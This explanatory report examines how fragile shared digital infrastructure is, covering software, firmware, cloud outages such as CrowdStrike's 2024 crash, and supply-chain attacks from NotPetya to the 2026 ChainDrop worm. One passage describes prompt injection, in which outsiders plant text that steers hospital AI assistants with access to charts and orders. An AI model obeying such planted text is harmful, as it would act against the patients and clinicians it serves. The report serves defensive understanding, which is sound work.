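# How fragile is digital infrastructure to AI-driven attacks on software, firmware and AI systems?

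## What are the parts of digital infrastructure, and how can each be attacked?

Digital infrastructure is the software, devices and remote services that other organisations rely on to operate. It includes operating systems, shared code, network equipment, rented data centres and, increasingly, AI models. Banks, hospitals, airlines and utilities buy most of these parts from the same small group of suppliers. Sharing makes the parts cheaper and often better, since a large supplier can afford more testing than any one hospital. But it also means that a flaw in one part can be present in thousands of organisations at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems stop together because they share a component.

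Finding flaws in code and writing the tools to exploit them used to take scarce expertise. Dash (2026) argued in *Y2K 2.0* that large language models had made both so easy that an attacker could tailor an attack to each victim's particular mix of software, instead of using the same one on everybody as before. Judging this claim takes some knowledge of what there is to attack.

This section uses a hospital's appointment system as its example, because such systems are ordinary and people notice when they stop. In October 2026, a cyberattack on Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska, forced staff to use paper and disrupted appointments while the hospital replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). The emergency room stayed open, but critical patients had to go elsewhere. Earlier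 that month, doctors at a clinic in Ruston, Louisiana, lost both their patient records and their schedules, according to DysruptionHub's *Reported cyberattack disrupts care at Green Clinic in Louisiana* (2026), though the clinic had not publicly confirmed the cause. RSM's *Healthcare industry trend watch* (2026) cites a healthcare survey in which 53% of respondents expected billing, claims and scheduling to stop immediately if their electronic records system went down.

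### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example in an appointment system |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw in a system that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not allow | The booking page fails to check who is asking, so one patient can open another's visits |
| Exploit | Code or input that makes practical use of a vulnerability | A script that uses the missing check to copy everybody's visits |
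| Patch | A change to software or firmware that removes a vulnerability | The supplier adds the check |
| Zero-day | A vulnerability its maker does not yet know of, so no fix exists | An attacker notices the missing check before the supplier does |
| N-day | A publicly known vulnerability that many users have not yet fixed | The patch is out, and the hospital plans to install it next month |
| Update channel | The trusted route by which a supplier installs new code or settings on customers' machines | The service that delivers the patch overnight |
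| Worm | Malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine | One infected reception computer infects the rest of the building |
| AI agent | An AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line | An assistant that finds a free slot, books it and messages the patient |

Official definitions of a vulnerability differ slightly. The US standards institute NIST includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code, according to definitions collected by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. This breadth is useful because it covers breaches that don't require a programming error. RUSI's *Mass Criticality*, by Aybars Tuncdogan, describes one at the South Korean retailer Coupang, where a former senior engineer reportedly kept some access after leaving, and the resulting breach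 exposed data from 33.7 million customer accounts.

"Zero-day" can also mean an attack. NIST's *zero day attack* defines it as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. Once the vulnerability is public, it becomes an N-day, as TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* explains. A hospital that has yet to install the patch is no safer after publication, because attackers now know where to look too. Some hospitals have no patch to install because they use "end-of-life" products, which their makers no longer support. Oliver Wyman's *Your Hospital’s Tech Debt Is A Silent Patient Safety Crisis* cites a 2023 US health department report in which 96% of hospitals said they still used end-of-life operating systems or other software with known vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't show how much of each hospital's technology is outdated. In the consultancy's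 own work with several regional health systems, an average of over 30% of technology assets were past end of life.

### Down from the booking screen

**The application.** The receptionist sees the electronic health record, a program that can hold the appointment book together with notes, prescriptions and bills. Three companies have about four-fifths of the market among American acute-care hospitals. In 2025, Epic Systems had 43.7%, Oracle Health 21.9% and MEDITECH 14.7%, according to figures from the research firm KLAS reported in TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. Epic says it reaches more than 3,700 hospitals and 325 million patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

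The supplier writes the program and its updates, while the hospital's staff choose the settings and decide who may log in. A serious flaw could let an intruder do whatever the program can do, including reading records, cancelling visits and altering a medication list. Hospitals that buy from Epic share its code, but they generally do not all share one running copy. A break-in at one hospital therefore does not automatically give the attacker access to the next, and the attacker has to repeat the work. AI could change how much effort that takes.

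**Code libraries.** Developers build programs largely from libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code for jobs such as encrypting a message or drawing a calendar. Much of this code is open source, meaning anyone is free to read and reuse it. According to Dash, developers assume that somebody else who uses the code has probably checked it.

Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* reports audit data from the security firm Black Duck that shows how much that assumption has to cover. The average commercial codebase contains well over a thousand components. Many came in only because another component needed them, so no developer on the project chose them. More than nine in ten codebases include parts that are years out of date or show no recent development. The mean number of known vulnerabilities per codebase rose from 280 to 581 in a single year,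 though the increase exaggerates the problem. A few applications with tens of thousands of findings pull the mean up, and part of the rise came from the Linux kernel team, which began issuing its own vulnerability identifiers in 2024 and added thousands. The share of codebases with a high or critical flaw fell slightly.

A flaw in a library can give an attacker the same access as any program that uses the vulnerable part. A library's maintainers are the people who can change it, and according to Black Duck's Tim Mackey, the vast majority of open-source projects have fewer than five. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can go further and publish malicious code under a trusted name. In npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, a worm that spread through shared code compromised hundreds of packages and exposed a large number of credentials before defenders contained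 it.

**The operating system.** The operating system, often Windows on a reception desk computer, runs underneath the programs and shares out the machine's memory, files and devices among them. Microsoft supplies Windows, but others can change it too. Makers of printers, graphics cards and security products add their own code, and the hospital's administrators decide what to install.

Privilege is what a piece of code may do on the machine that runs it. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes two levels of privilege, which the processor enforces. Applications run in user mode. Windows gives each one a private range of memory addresses, so one application cannot alter another's data, and if one crashes, the others keep running. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode along with many drivers, the programs that control devices. All kernel-mode code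 shares one range of addresses, so a kernel-mode driver that writes to the wrong address by mistake can damage data belonging to Windows or another driver. If a kernel-mode driver crashes, the whole machine crashes.

The lack of barriers inside the kernel also helps attackers. Malicious code in an ordinary application has to work within that application's limits, but in the kernel it can read other programs' memory, hide its own files and switch off antivirus software. Attackers who get in through an application therefore often look for another vulnerability that will raise their privilege.

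Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, calls the kernel the operating system's most powerful environment. Security products have long run there to monitor the rest of the system, so a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike was able to disable millions of Windows computers in 2024. Microsoft announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) a private preview, for selected security firms, of a way to run such products in user mode, where ordinary applications run.

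**Firmware** starts a computer before Windows can run. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines it as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. Almost every electronic device contains some, so the appointment system depends on firmware in its network switches and printers as well as in its computers. The maker of the device or of a component supplies the firmware and issues any updates. Often there are none, and NIST notes that a device's owner may rarely or never update the firmware during the device's life.

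On most modern computers, the firmware follows a standard called UEFI, the successor to the older BIOS. Firmware runs first, so malicious firmware can tamper with the operating system as it loads, before any security product is running. *Securing UEFI* (Sarvepalli, 2023) notes that firmware often stays active in the background after start-up, so the tampering may continue. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and colleagues) describes the BIOS's "unique and privileged position" and says an attacker could corrupt it to disable the machine permanently, or hide lasting malware in it.

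How long malware lasts depends on which part of the device the attacker reaches. Spring and Radesky's *A Call to Action*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes malware that survives a restart, malware that survives reinstalling the operating system, and malware that survives a new hard drive because it sits on the motherboard or in another component. In the last case, it says, the owner basically has to throw the device away. Most incident responders consider a machine clean once they have reinstalled the operating system, so firmware malware can outlast an apparently successful clean-up. One defence is Secure Boot, a check that should let only approved software start. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) warns that organisations that neglect Secure Boot's settings may be more exposed to this kind of malware.

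**The cloud provider.** Part of the appointment system may run outside the building, on computing power and storage rented from a cloud provider's data centres. Three providers received most of the worldwide spending on these services in the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). These shares don't measure how many hospitals would stop working if one provider failed.

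Here the provider's engineers and automated systems make the changes, and the hospital controls little beyond its own data, accounts and settings. Unlike the separate copies of Epic, this is one running service that all customers share, so a flaw in the provider's systems could expose or halt many of them together, and none could patch it. Companies that carry web traffic also run shared services. On 18 November 2025, a configuration file generated by Cloudflare's own systems caused a crash that stalled ChatGPT, X and the websites of hospitals, banks and government bodies. Tuncdogan cites the outage to argue that ordinary-looking services have become critical infrastructure without anyone classifying them that way.

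### Up to the AI assistant

The newest layer consists of AI assistants that sit on top of the application. Epic's assistant for patients, Emmie, could already propose appointment times and answer questions about test results when Advisory Board (2025) described it. Art, the assistant for clinicians, will search notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data across a patient's chart to answer questions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. These tools take actions as well as reading data. One version of Art listens to a visit, drafts the doctor's note and queues orders. Epic promises in *Real results right now* (2026) that Penny, its billing assistant, will in time complete coding sessions and submit appeals independently, within limits that each organisation sets.

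Hospitals have adopted AI quickly. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but this figure does not distinguish light use from heavy use. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using Epic had adopted tools that listen to patient visits and write them up.

Epic, whoever trained the underlying model, and the hospital can all change how such an assistant behaves. Fierce Healthcare reports that a new Epic platform lets customers build their own agents without writing code, with wide release due in 2027. Unlike with the lower layers, an outsider may also be able to steer an assistant just by placing text where it will read it, which security researchers call prompt injection. What a successful attacker gains depends on the assistant's permissions. If the hospital has let it read every chart and queue orders,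 it can do harm without kernel privilege, so "privilege" for an AI system has to include its authority over data and actions as well as its place in the machine.

Some writers call systems like these "cognitive systems", but the phrase has no settled meaning in security writing. It can refer to AI software, while related phrases such as "cognitive security" often concern the manipulation of human minds. Here, a cognitive system means an AI model or agent that interprets information and decides or acts on it. The term also includes the people who rely on the model or agent when an attack works by deceiving them, as when a false summary leads a doctor to cancel a needed visit.

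### What "fragile" means

People call a system fragile when it is easy to break into, when its failure spreads widely, or when it takes a long time to recover. A system can have one of these weaknesses without the others. Breaching Coupang took only an account that somebody had failed to close. Cloudflare's failure in November 2025 spread across the world without an intruder. The attack in Falls City struck one small hospital, but the hospital had to replace its computers and network to recover.

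Fragility here covers how easily attackers can break in, how far the damage spreads and how quickly systems recover. These problems have different remedies. NIST's firmware guidelines describe separate mechanisms for protecting against unauthorised changes, detecting them and recovering from them. Tuncdogan proposes that organisations run their backup systems on a different cloud platform or operating system from their main ones. This would help prevent one failure from disabling both, but it wouldn't make either system harder to break into.

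## How can one faulty update stop millions of machines?

An update channel lets a supplier repair thousands of machines from its own office, and customers' machines install what arrives without anyone having to check it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file through its channel, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many belonged to large organisations that run critical services. The crashes disrupted air travel, banking and health care. RUSI notes that Delta Air Lines alone allegedly lost close to $500 million.

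### A list one item too short

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike tests new versions of the sensor's code at length, then releases them to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers may choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company sends out detection rules faster so that the sensor can keep up with new methods of attack. These rules are data, not code, and describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the gradual release and the customer's right to wait applied only to the sensor's code, and the rules went straight to everyone.

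CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company released a sensor version with a new type of rule. The new type catches attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature for passing data between programs. CrowdStrike's definition of it listed 21 fields that a rule could compare with activity on the computer, but the code that collected the values for comparison supplied only 20.

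The missing value did no harm for almost five months because CrowdStrike's automated tests, and the four rules it released in March and April, all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to fetch the value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules of this type, and one had a real pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program the company uses to check such files before release, compared the rules with the written definition, which also listed 21 fields, and passed them. CrowdStrike did not separately test the new rules in a working sensor. It relied on the validator, a stress test from March and the good record of the earlier rules.

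On customers' computers, the sensor then tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. The code lacked a bounds check, which would have caught the error by comparing the requested position with the length of the list. The sensor instead read whatever was in memory just past the end of the list, treated it as an address and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, and because the code ran in one of CrowdStrike's kernel drivers, the error crashed the whole computer.

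Security companies accept that risk partly because a kernel driver can start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs, as Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains. A kernel driver is also harder for an intruder with administrator rights to switch off.

This account is CrowdStrike's own, but Microsoft examined crash reports from customers and confirmed the invalid read in CrowdStrike's driver, though it did not trace how the file had caused it. CrowdStrike's engineers made two small repairs, either of which would have prevented the crash. On the day of the failure, they wrote a check that counts the fields when they build the sensor, and six days later they added the bounds check.

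### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. During those 78 minutes, it could reach any Windows computer that was online and had a recent enough version of the company's sensor. Computers that stayed off until after 05:27 were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines.

In a staged rollout, the supplier releases an update to a small share of machines and widens the release only if nothing breaks. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those 8.5 million computers, the same mistake would have crashed 85,000. If it had tried the update on its own computers first, it might have spared its customers, because the crashes came soon after the file arrived. The company has since introduced staged releases for its rules and given customers more control over when they receive them.

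Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed again before they could download a correction, because the file was already on their disks and CrowdStrike's driver loads early in start-up. BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations* describes how staff had to go to the machines and remove the file by hand. Where BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, protected the disk, they often needed that machine's recovery key as well. An organisation with thousands of computers in many buildings could need thousands of visits.

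Microsoft (2024) reported that more than 5,000 support engineers worked around the clock to help customers, and it also released a recovery tool. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike. That figure counts computers, so it does not show when airline desks or hospital wards returned to normal.

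### The failures at Amazon and Cloudflare in 2025

When Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed in October 2025, the fault lay in a service that customers shared, so they had no machines of their own to repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the system that keeps the addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Computers find each other on the internet through DNS, a directory that turns names into numerical addresses. Amazon updates its DNS records automatically. One program plans where each name should point, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. The copies run in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

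Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one of the three copies was running unusually slowly. It first checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had applied a newer one, which the slow copy overwrote. Meanwhile the other copy had begun a routine clean-up of old plans, and it deleted the one that the slow copy had just applied. This left DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia with an empty record, which the automation could not repair. The fault required two copies working at once, so running several copies as a precaution against one kind of failure had made another kind possible.

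Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another twelve. Amazon's system for starting rented computers has to check in regularly with each physical server, and it could not do so without the database. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. After engineers cleared the queue, new machines started without working network connections, and automatic health checks then took healthy equipment out of service. Rented computers that were already running continued to run.

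The failure also affected customers whose systems were outside Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region with one common type of login, because a defect made the software rely on a service in Northern Virginia. An organisation could have spread its systems across continents and still have depended on Northern Virginia without knowing it.

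Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, had two failures soon afterwards. The first, on 18 November, began with a change to the permissions on a database, according to the company's report (Cloudflare (2025)). A query then started returning duplicate entries, and Cloudflare used its results to build a file of traits for recognising automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but now it had more than 200, the most that the software could accept. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine on the network, and the software crashed.

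Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The database produced a new file every five minutes. Some files were good because the permissions change had not reached every part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the failures began.

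The failure of 5 December began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a critical vulnerability that researchers had disclosed in React, a toolkit developers use to build web pages. To catch attacks on the flaw, Cloudflare gradually rolled out a change that let its filter inspect up to a megabyte of each incoming request, eight times as much as before (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, so they turned it off using a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves returned errors for 25 minutes.

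CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both released new code slowly and carefully but sent out rules or settings quickly, and the quick releases caused the damage. Both companies wanted speed because they were responding to attackers. But data can crash a program, just as code can, if the program doesn't check it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* finds that both of the company's outages involved code written on the assumption that its inputs would always be valid. The company now releases most internal settings gradually, as it does code.

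The reach of a bad update is a poor guide to how long the damage will last, because recovery depends heavily on whether the update channel still works afterwards. Cloudflare's servers still accepted instructions after the December failure, so the correction spread through the same channel in about a minute once engineers sent it. CrowdStrike's file, by contrast, disabled the computers that had to receive the repair.

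### The arithmetic of a shared component

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of an outage in a given year. On average, 10 go down, whether each has its own separate causes of failure or all 1,000 depend on one component that has a 1% chance of failing. The average is the number of organisations multiplied by the chance for each, so it doesn't depend on whether they fail together.

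The spread around the average is very different.

| Cause of failure | Average number down | Chance that none go down | Chance that more than 20 go down | Chance that all 1,000 go down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes, 1% each | 10 | 0.004% | 0.15% | Effectively zero |
| One shared component, 1% | 10 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate causes, 0.9% each, plus a shared component, 0.1% | About 10 | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.1% |

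When outages have separate causes, usually between 4 and 16 organisations go down in a year, and more than 20 do so about once in 670 years. When one shared component causes every outage, no organisations go down in 99 years out of 100, and all of them do in the other. Real organisations are closer to the third row, because they have their own faults as well as common suppliers. The shared component accounts for only a tenth of each organisation's risk in that row, but when a year has more than 20 outages, it usually has 1,000.

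A thousand outages in one year are worse than a thousand spread over a century, because the people affected cannot help each other. When the hospital in Falls City could not take critical patients, those patients went to other hospitals. If every hospital in the region had lost its systems that day, the patients would have had nowhere to go, and all the hospitals would have been calling the same suppliers for engineers.

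A single hospital choosing software has little reason to consider this, because its own chance of an outage is 1% in each of the first two rows. A large supplier's product may well be more reliable, and if it is, the hospital is right to buy it. Suppose sharing one supplier's software cuts each hospital's risk from 1% to 0.1%. The average number of outages falls from 10 to 1, but each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of an outage at every hospital at once.

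### The argument over monoculture

Security specialists use the word "monoculture", borrowed from the farming term for a field planted with a single crop, to describe a world in which most computers run the same software. The best-known warning about this is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), in which Daniel Geer and six co-authors, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop computers had become a danger to national security.

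Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why malware does more damage to widely used products. Attackers prefer them as targets, and an infection spreads faster because the next machine it reaches is more likely to run the same software. The first reason doesn't apply to accidents, since CrowdStrike's error would have been just as likely if the company had had a hundred customers.

In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer estimated the chance that every computer in an organisation is infected, assuming that an infection in one spreads to all the rest. If each of *y* users has a chance *x* of letting an infection in, the chance of total infection is 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*y*</sup>. With 5,000 users, it reaches 50% when each user's risk is about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 users, a risk of 1 in 144,000 is enough. The estimate is rough, and its assumption is a strong one because networks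 often have internal barriers, but it shows how identical machines can make a large organisation's security depend on its least careful user.

Critics mostly accepted that monoculture is dangerous but doubted that diversity was the remedy. Diversity costs money, because staff have to learn, buy and support several products. Schneier conceded this in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, saying that "monoculture is attractive because it is cheaper". RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) objected that an organisation with two operating systems has to keep track of the vulnerabilities in both. Running two systems can also slow repairs, since staff must test and install two sets of patches. Geer himself lists consistent management as the main argument for uniformity.

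Bradner (2004) questioned whether enough alternative operating systems existed. Ten unrelated ones would leave only about a tenth of an organisation exposed to any one flaw, but he doubted that anyone could name more than three for personal computers. Schneier (2010) still considered monoculture dangerous, but in *Software Monoculture* he put more weight than before on protecting the systems already in use.

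*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommends running the same software everywhere, so that staff have only one product to manage, and diversifying it automatically. For instance, a computer can place the parts of a program at different memory addresses on each machine, so that an exploit built for one copy fails on the next. This would have done little against CrowdStrike's fault, because every copy of the sensor had the same list of 20 values.

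The recent failures give some support to each side. Windows computers crashed in July 2024 while Linux machines kept running, but RUSI points out that a separate fault in CrowdStrike's software had caused outages on some Linux servers earlier that year without affecting Windows. An organisation using both systems would have had two outages, but would have kept part of its operations going during each.

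Two Cloudflare outages in late 2025 allow a similar comparison, because the company was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. In November, customers on the new version got errors. Traffic kept flowing on the old version, but the software scored every visitor as a likely robot, so some websites turned real people away. In December, only the old version failed. If Cloudflare had already finished the move, it would have avoided the December outage, but more customers would have got errors in November. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) describes this trade-off, in which diversity makes a single catastrophe less likely but adds more places where something can go wrong.

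For essential services, the trade is often worth making, because a partial failure leaves someone able to help. It makes most sense for the few parts whose failure would stop everything else, such as a hospital's backup records, since duplicating every product would cost too much. Diversity also protects against deliberate attacks, partly because an attacker has to work out how to break into each different system. If AI makes that work easy, as Dash argues, diversity will protect less against attacks than it used to, though it will still protect against accidents as well as before.

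### What accidents reveal about attacks

These failures show that CrowdStrike's update channel could change millions of computers in little over an hour, and that Cloudflare's could change its whole network in seconds, before any customer had time to object. Anyone who controls such a channel could do the same. After the CrowdStrike failure, Edward Lucas wrote for CEPA that computers that accept automatic updates are in effect under remote control, and that a hostile state could use this to steal or scramble data around the world.

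The CrowdStrike crashes are poor evidence of how easily an outsider could take control of these computers. CrowdStrike's own staff sent the faulty file, and they had every permission they needed. The bug made the sensor read from the wrong place in memory, which crashed the computer but did not let anyone run code on it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company and an outside reviewer found no way for an attacker to exploit the bug. To take control, an attacker would have had to break into CrowdStrike or find a different flaw.

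An attack through the same channel could do more lasting harm. CrowdStrike noticed its mistake, withdrew the file and told customers how to remove it, after which the computers worked again. An attacker could choose the worst moment, erase data as well as stop machines, and interfere with the repair. But many attackers want money or secrets, and a spy who crashed 8.5 million computers would lose access to them. We can't tell from the accidents how often someone would have both the access and the desire to cause that much disruption.

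They do show that a vulnerability can cause an outage without anyone exploiting it. On 5 December, Cloudflare was rushing to protect its customers from the flaw in React when one of its own changes took down their websites. If AI uncovers serious flaws faster, suppliers will have to make more of these urgent changes.

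## How do attackers reach many victims through trusted updates and shared code?

The file that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 came from CrowdStrike, and customers' machines correctly accepted it as genuine. A supply-chain attack exploits the same trust in suppliers. The attacker puts malicious code into a program or library that the victims already use, and the victims install it as a routine update. By breaking into one supplier, an attacker can reach thousands of its customers without breaking into each one.

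### What a digital signature proves

Suppliers sign updates so that customers can detect forgeries. The supplier's computer calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Customers' machines hold a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the secret key signed that exact file. This stops an attacker from swapping the file on its way to the customer.

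But the calculation works just as well on harmful code. The signature is still valid if an attacker inserts it before the supplier signs, steals the supplier's key, or joins the project and earns the right to sign.

### From NotPetya to Shai-Hulud

| Attack | Way in | Reach | Known victims | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Updates to a Ukrainian accounting program | Most Ukrainian companies | Companies in dozens of countries | The victims, when their computers stopped |
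| SolarWinds, 2020 | The supplier's build system | About 18,000 organisations | About 100 companies and nine US agencies | A security company that was itself a victim, after almost nine months |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A contributor who became a maintainer | Test versions of several Linux systems | None | An engineer looking into slow logins, after five weeks |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | One maintainer's account | More than 500 packages | No reliable count | Outside developers and security companies |

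NotPetya did the most damage because the attackers intended it to be destructive. In spring 2017, they added a backdoor to updates of M.E.Doc, which most Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, and on 27 June they used it to distribute NotPetya. The program then spread by itself inside each company's network. It used a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, along with passwords it collected from infected machines, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and worldwide losses ran into billions of dollars. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

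The SolarWinds attackers wanted secrets and were much more selective. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the attackers were in the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished product, as early as 2019. They inserted their code during a build, so the developers' copy of the source looked normal, and SolarWinds signed the result. About 18,000 organisations received it.

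On each network, the hidden code waited up to two weeks and then sent out a message that helped the attackers identify the organisation. The attackers could then choose which organisations to break into. In February 2021, the White House said they had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about 0.6% of the organisations that had received the update.

Most Orion customers had little that a spy would want. Going further into a network also took skilled people, who had to find passwords, get into the email system and cover their tracks at each victim. Every extra victim raised the risk that the attackers would be caught and lose access to all the others. The operation ended this way in December 2020, when the security company FireEye investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account, found intruders in its network and traced them back to Orion.

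XZ Utils is a free compression tool that had a single volunteer maintainer in 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually became a maintainer too, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden way into the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. The project had given Jia Tan the right to sign releases, so the attack did not require stealing a key.

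Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depended on the library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*. But the malicious release had reached only test versions of the main Linux systems when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. If the hidden code had been faster, it might well have reached the versions that companies run on their servers. The case is therefore weak evidence that open-source developers reliably catch such attacks.

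In September 2025, attackers phished one npm maintainer, and their worm, Shai-Hulud, spread automatically from that account to more than 500 packages, according to VentureBeat (2026). When a developer installs a package, npm automatically runs any installation scripts in it with the developer's full permissions. Only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, according to research cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), but an average package relies on 79 others, and a script could be added to any of them. Shai-Hulud searched each developer's computer for credentials. If it found a token for publishing to npm, it added itself to the packages that the developer maintained, which exposed the users of those packages to the worm.

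Uthoff (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Risks and Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers, software companies and cloud providers all used affected packages. In November, a new version of the worm compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million downloads a week, according to the security company Datadog's count in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It could also destroy a user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, though Datadog did not show that every infection destroyed files.

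### Axios and ChainDrop in 2026

GitHub, which owns npm, responded to Shai-Hulud by overhauling how maintainers prove their identity. But on 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for fetching data over the web. VentureBeat reports that the attacker used a stolen long-lived token, which still worked despite the newer safeguards.

Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, on how the attack happened. About two weeks earlier, somebody posing as a company's founder invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what looked like profiles of its staff. He then joined a video meeting, apparently with several people, where he was told that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attacker control of the machine.

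The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC, and outsiders noticed around 01:00. They posted warnings on the project's page, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete them. Another maintainer stepped in but could not shut the attacker out, because the hijacked account had higher permissions, as Datadog Security Labs explains. That maintainer contacted npm, and the malicious versions were gone by 03:15.

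*The Axios Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that roughly 3% of Axios's users downloaded them in those three hours. One of those users was OpenAI, whose automated process for signing its Mac apps fetched the new version. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably did not get its signing certificate. With it, the attacker could have signed malware in OpenAI's name, so one supply-chain attack could have led to another. Vaughan partly blames OpenAI's failure to set a minimum age for new packages. A minimum age helps only if someone else finds the malware during the wait, and it can also delay patches.

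A larger attack followed on 4 August. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an investigation for the security company StepSecurity, reports that ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, poisoned 444 packages in under four hours. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged malicious releases within minutes. The first public alarm came 43 minutes after the attacker published the first major one, a version of a storage library called keyv. Very few victims had chosen keyv. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that most got it through other packages, commonly ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes.

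ChainDrop also got past a newer check, the provenance record that npm can attach to a package to identify its source code and the automated process that produced it. The malicious Axios versions had no such record, which Likhith considers the clearest warning sign in that case. The ChainDrop attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account, changed the source code there and let the project's own release process build and publish it. The resulting records were genuine, but they showed which code the process had built, not whether the maintainer had approved it. Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, raises the same objection about Axios, arguing that provenance would simply have confirmed the real maintainer's identity. Later in August, ten malicious versions of another npm package also carried valid records, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud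 npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

Nobody has a full count of ChainDrop's victims. The affected packages had a combined 2 billion downloads a month, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), but that measures their popularity, not how many people installed a malicious version. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, detected the worm running in 10 environments. It also found 453 public GitHub repositories, or code stores, that matched the worm's way of sending out stolen data, in only five accounts. Unit 42 can't see every network, so the true number of victims is probably higher.

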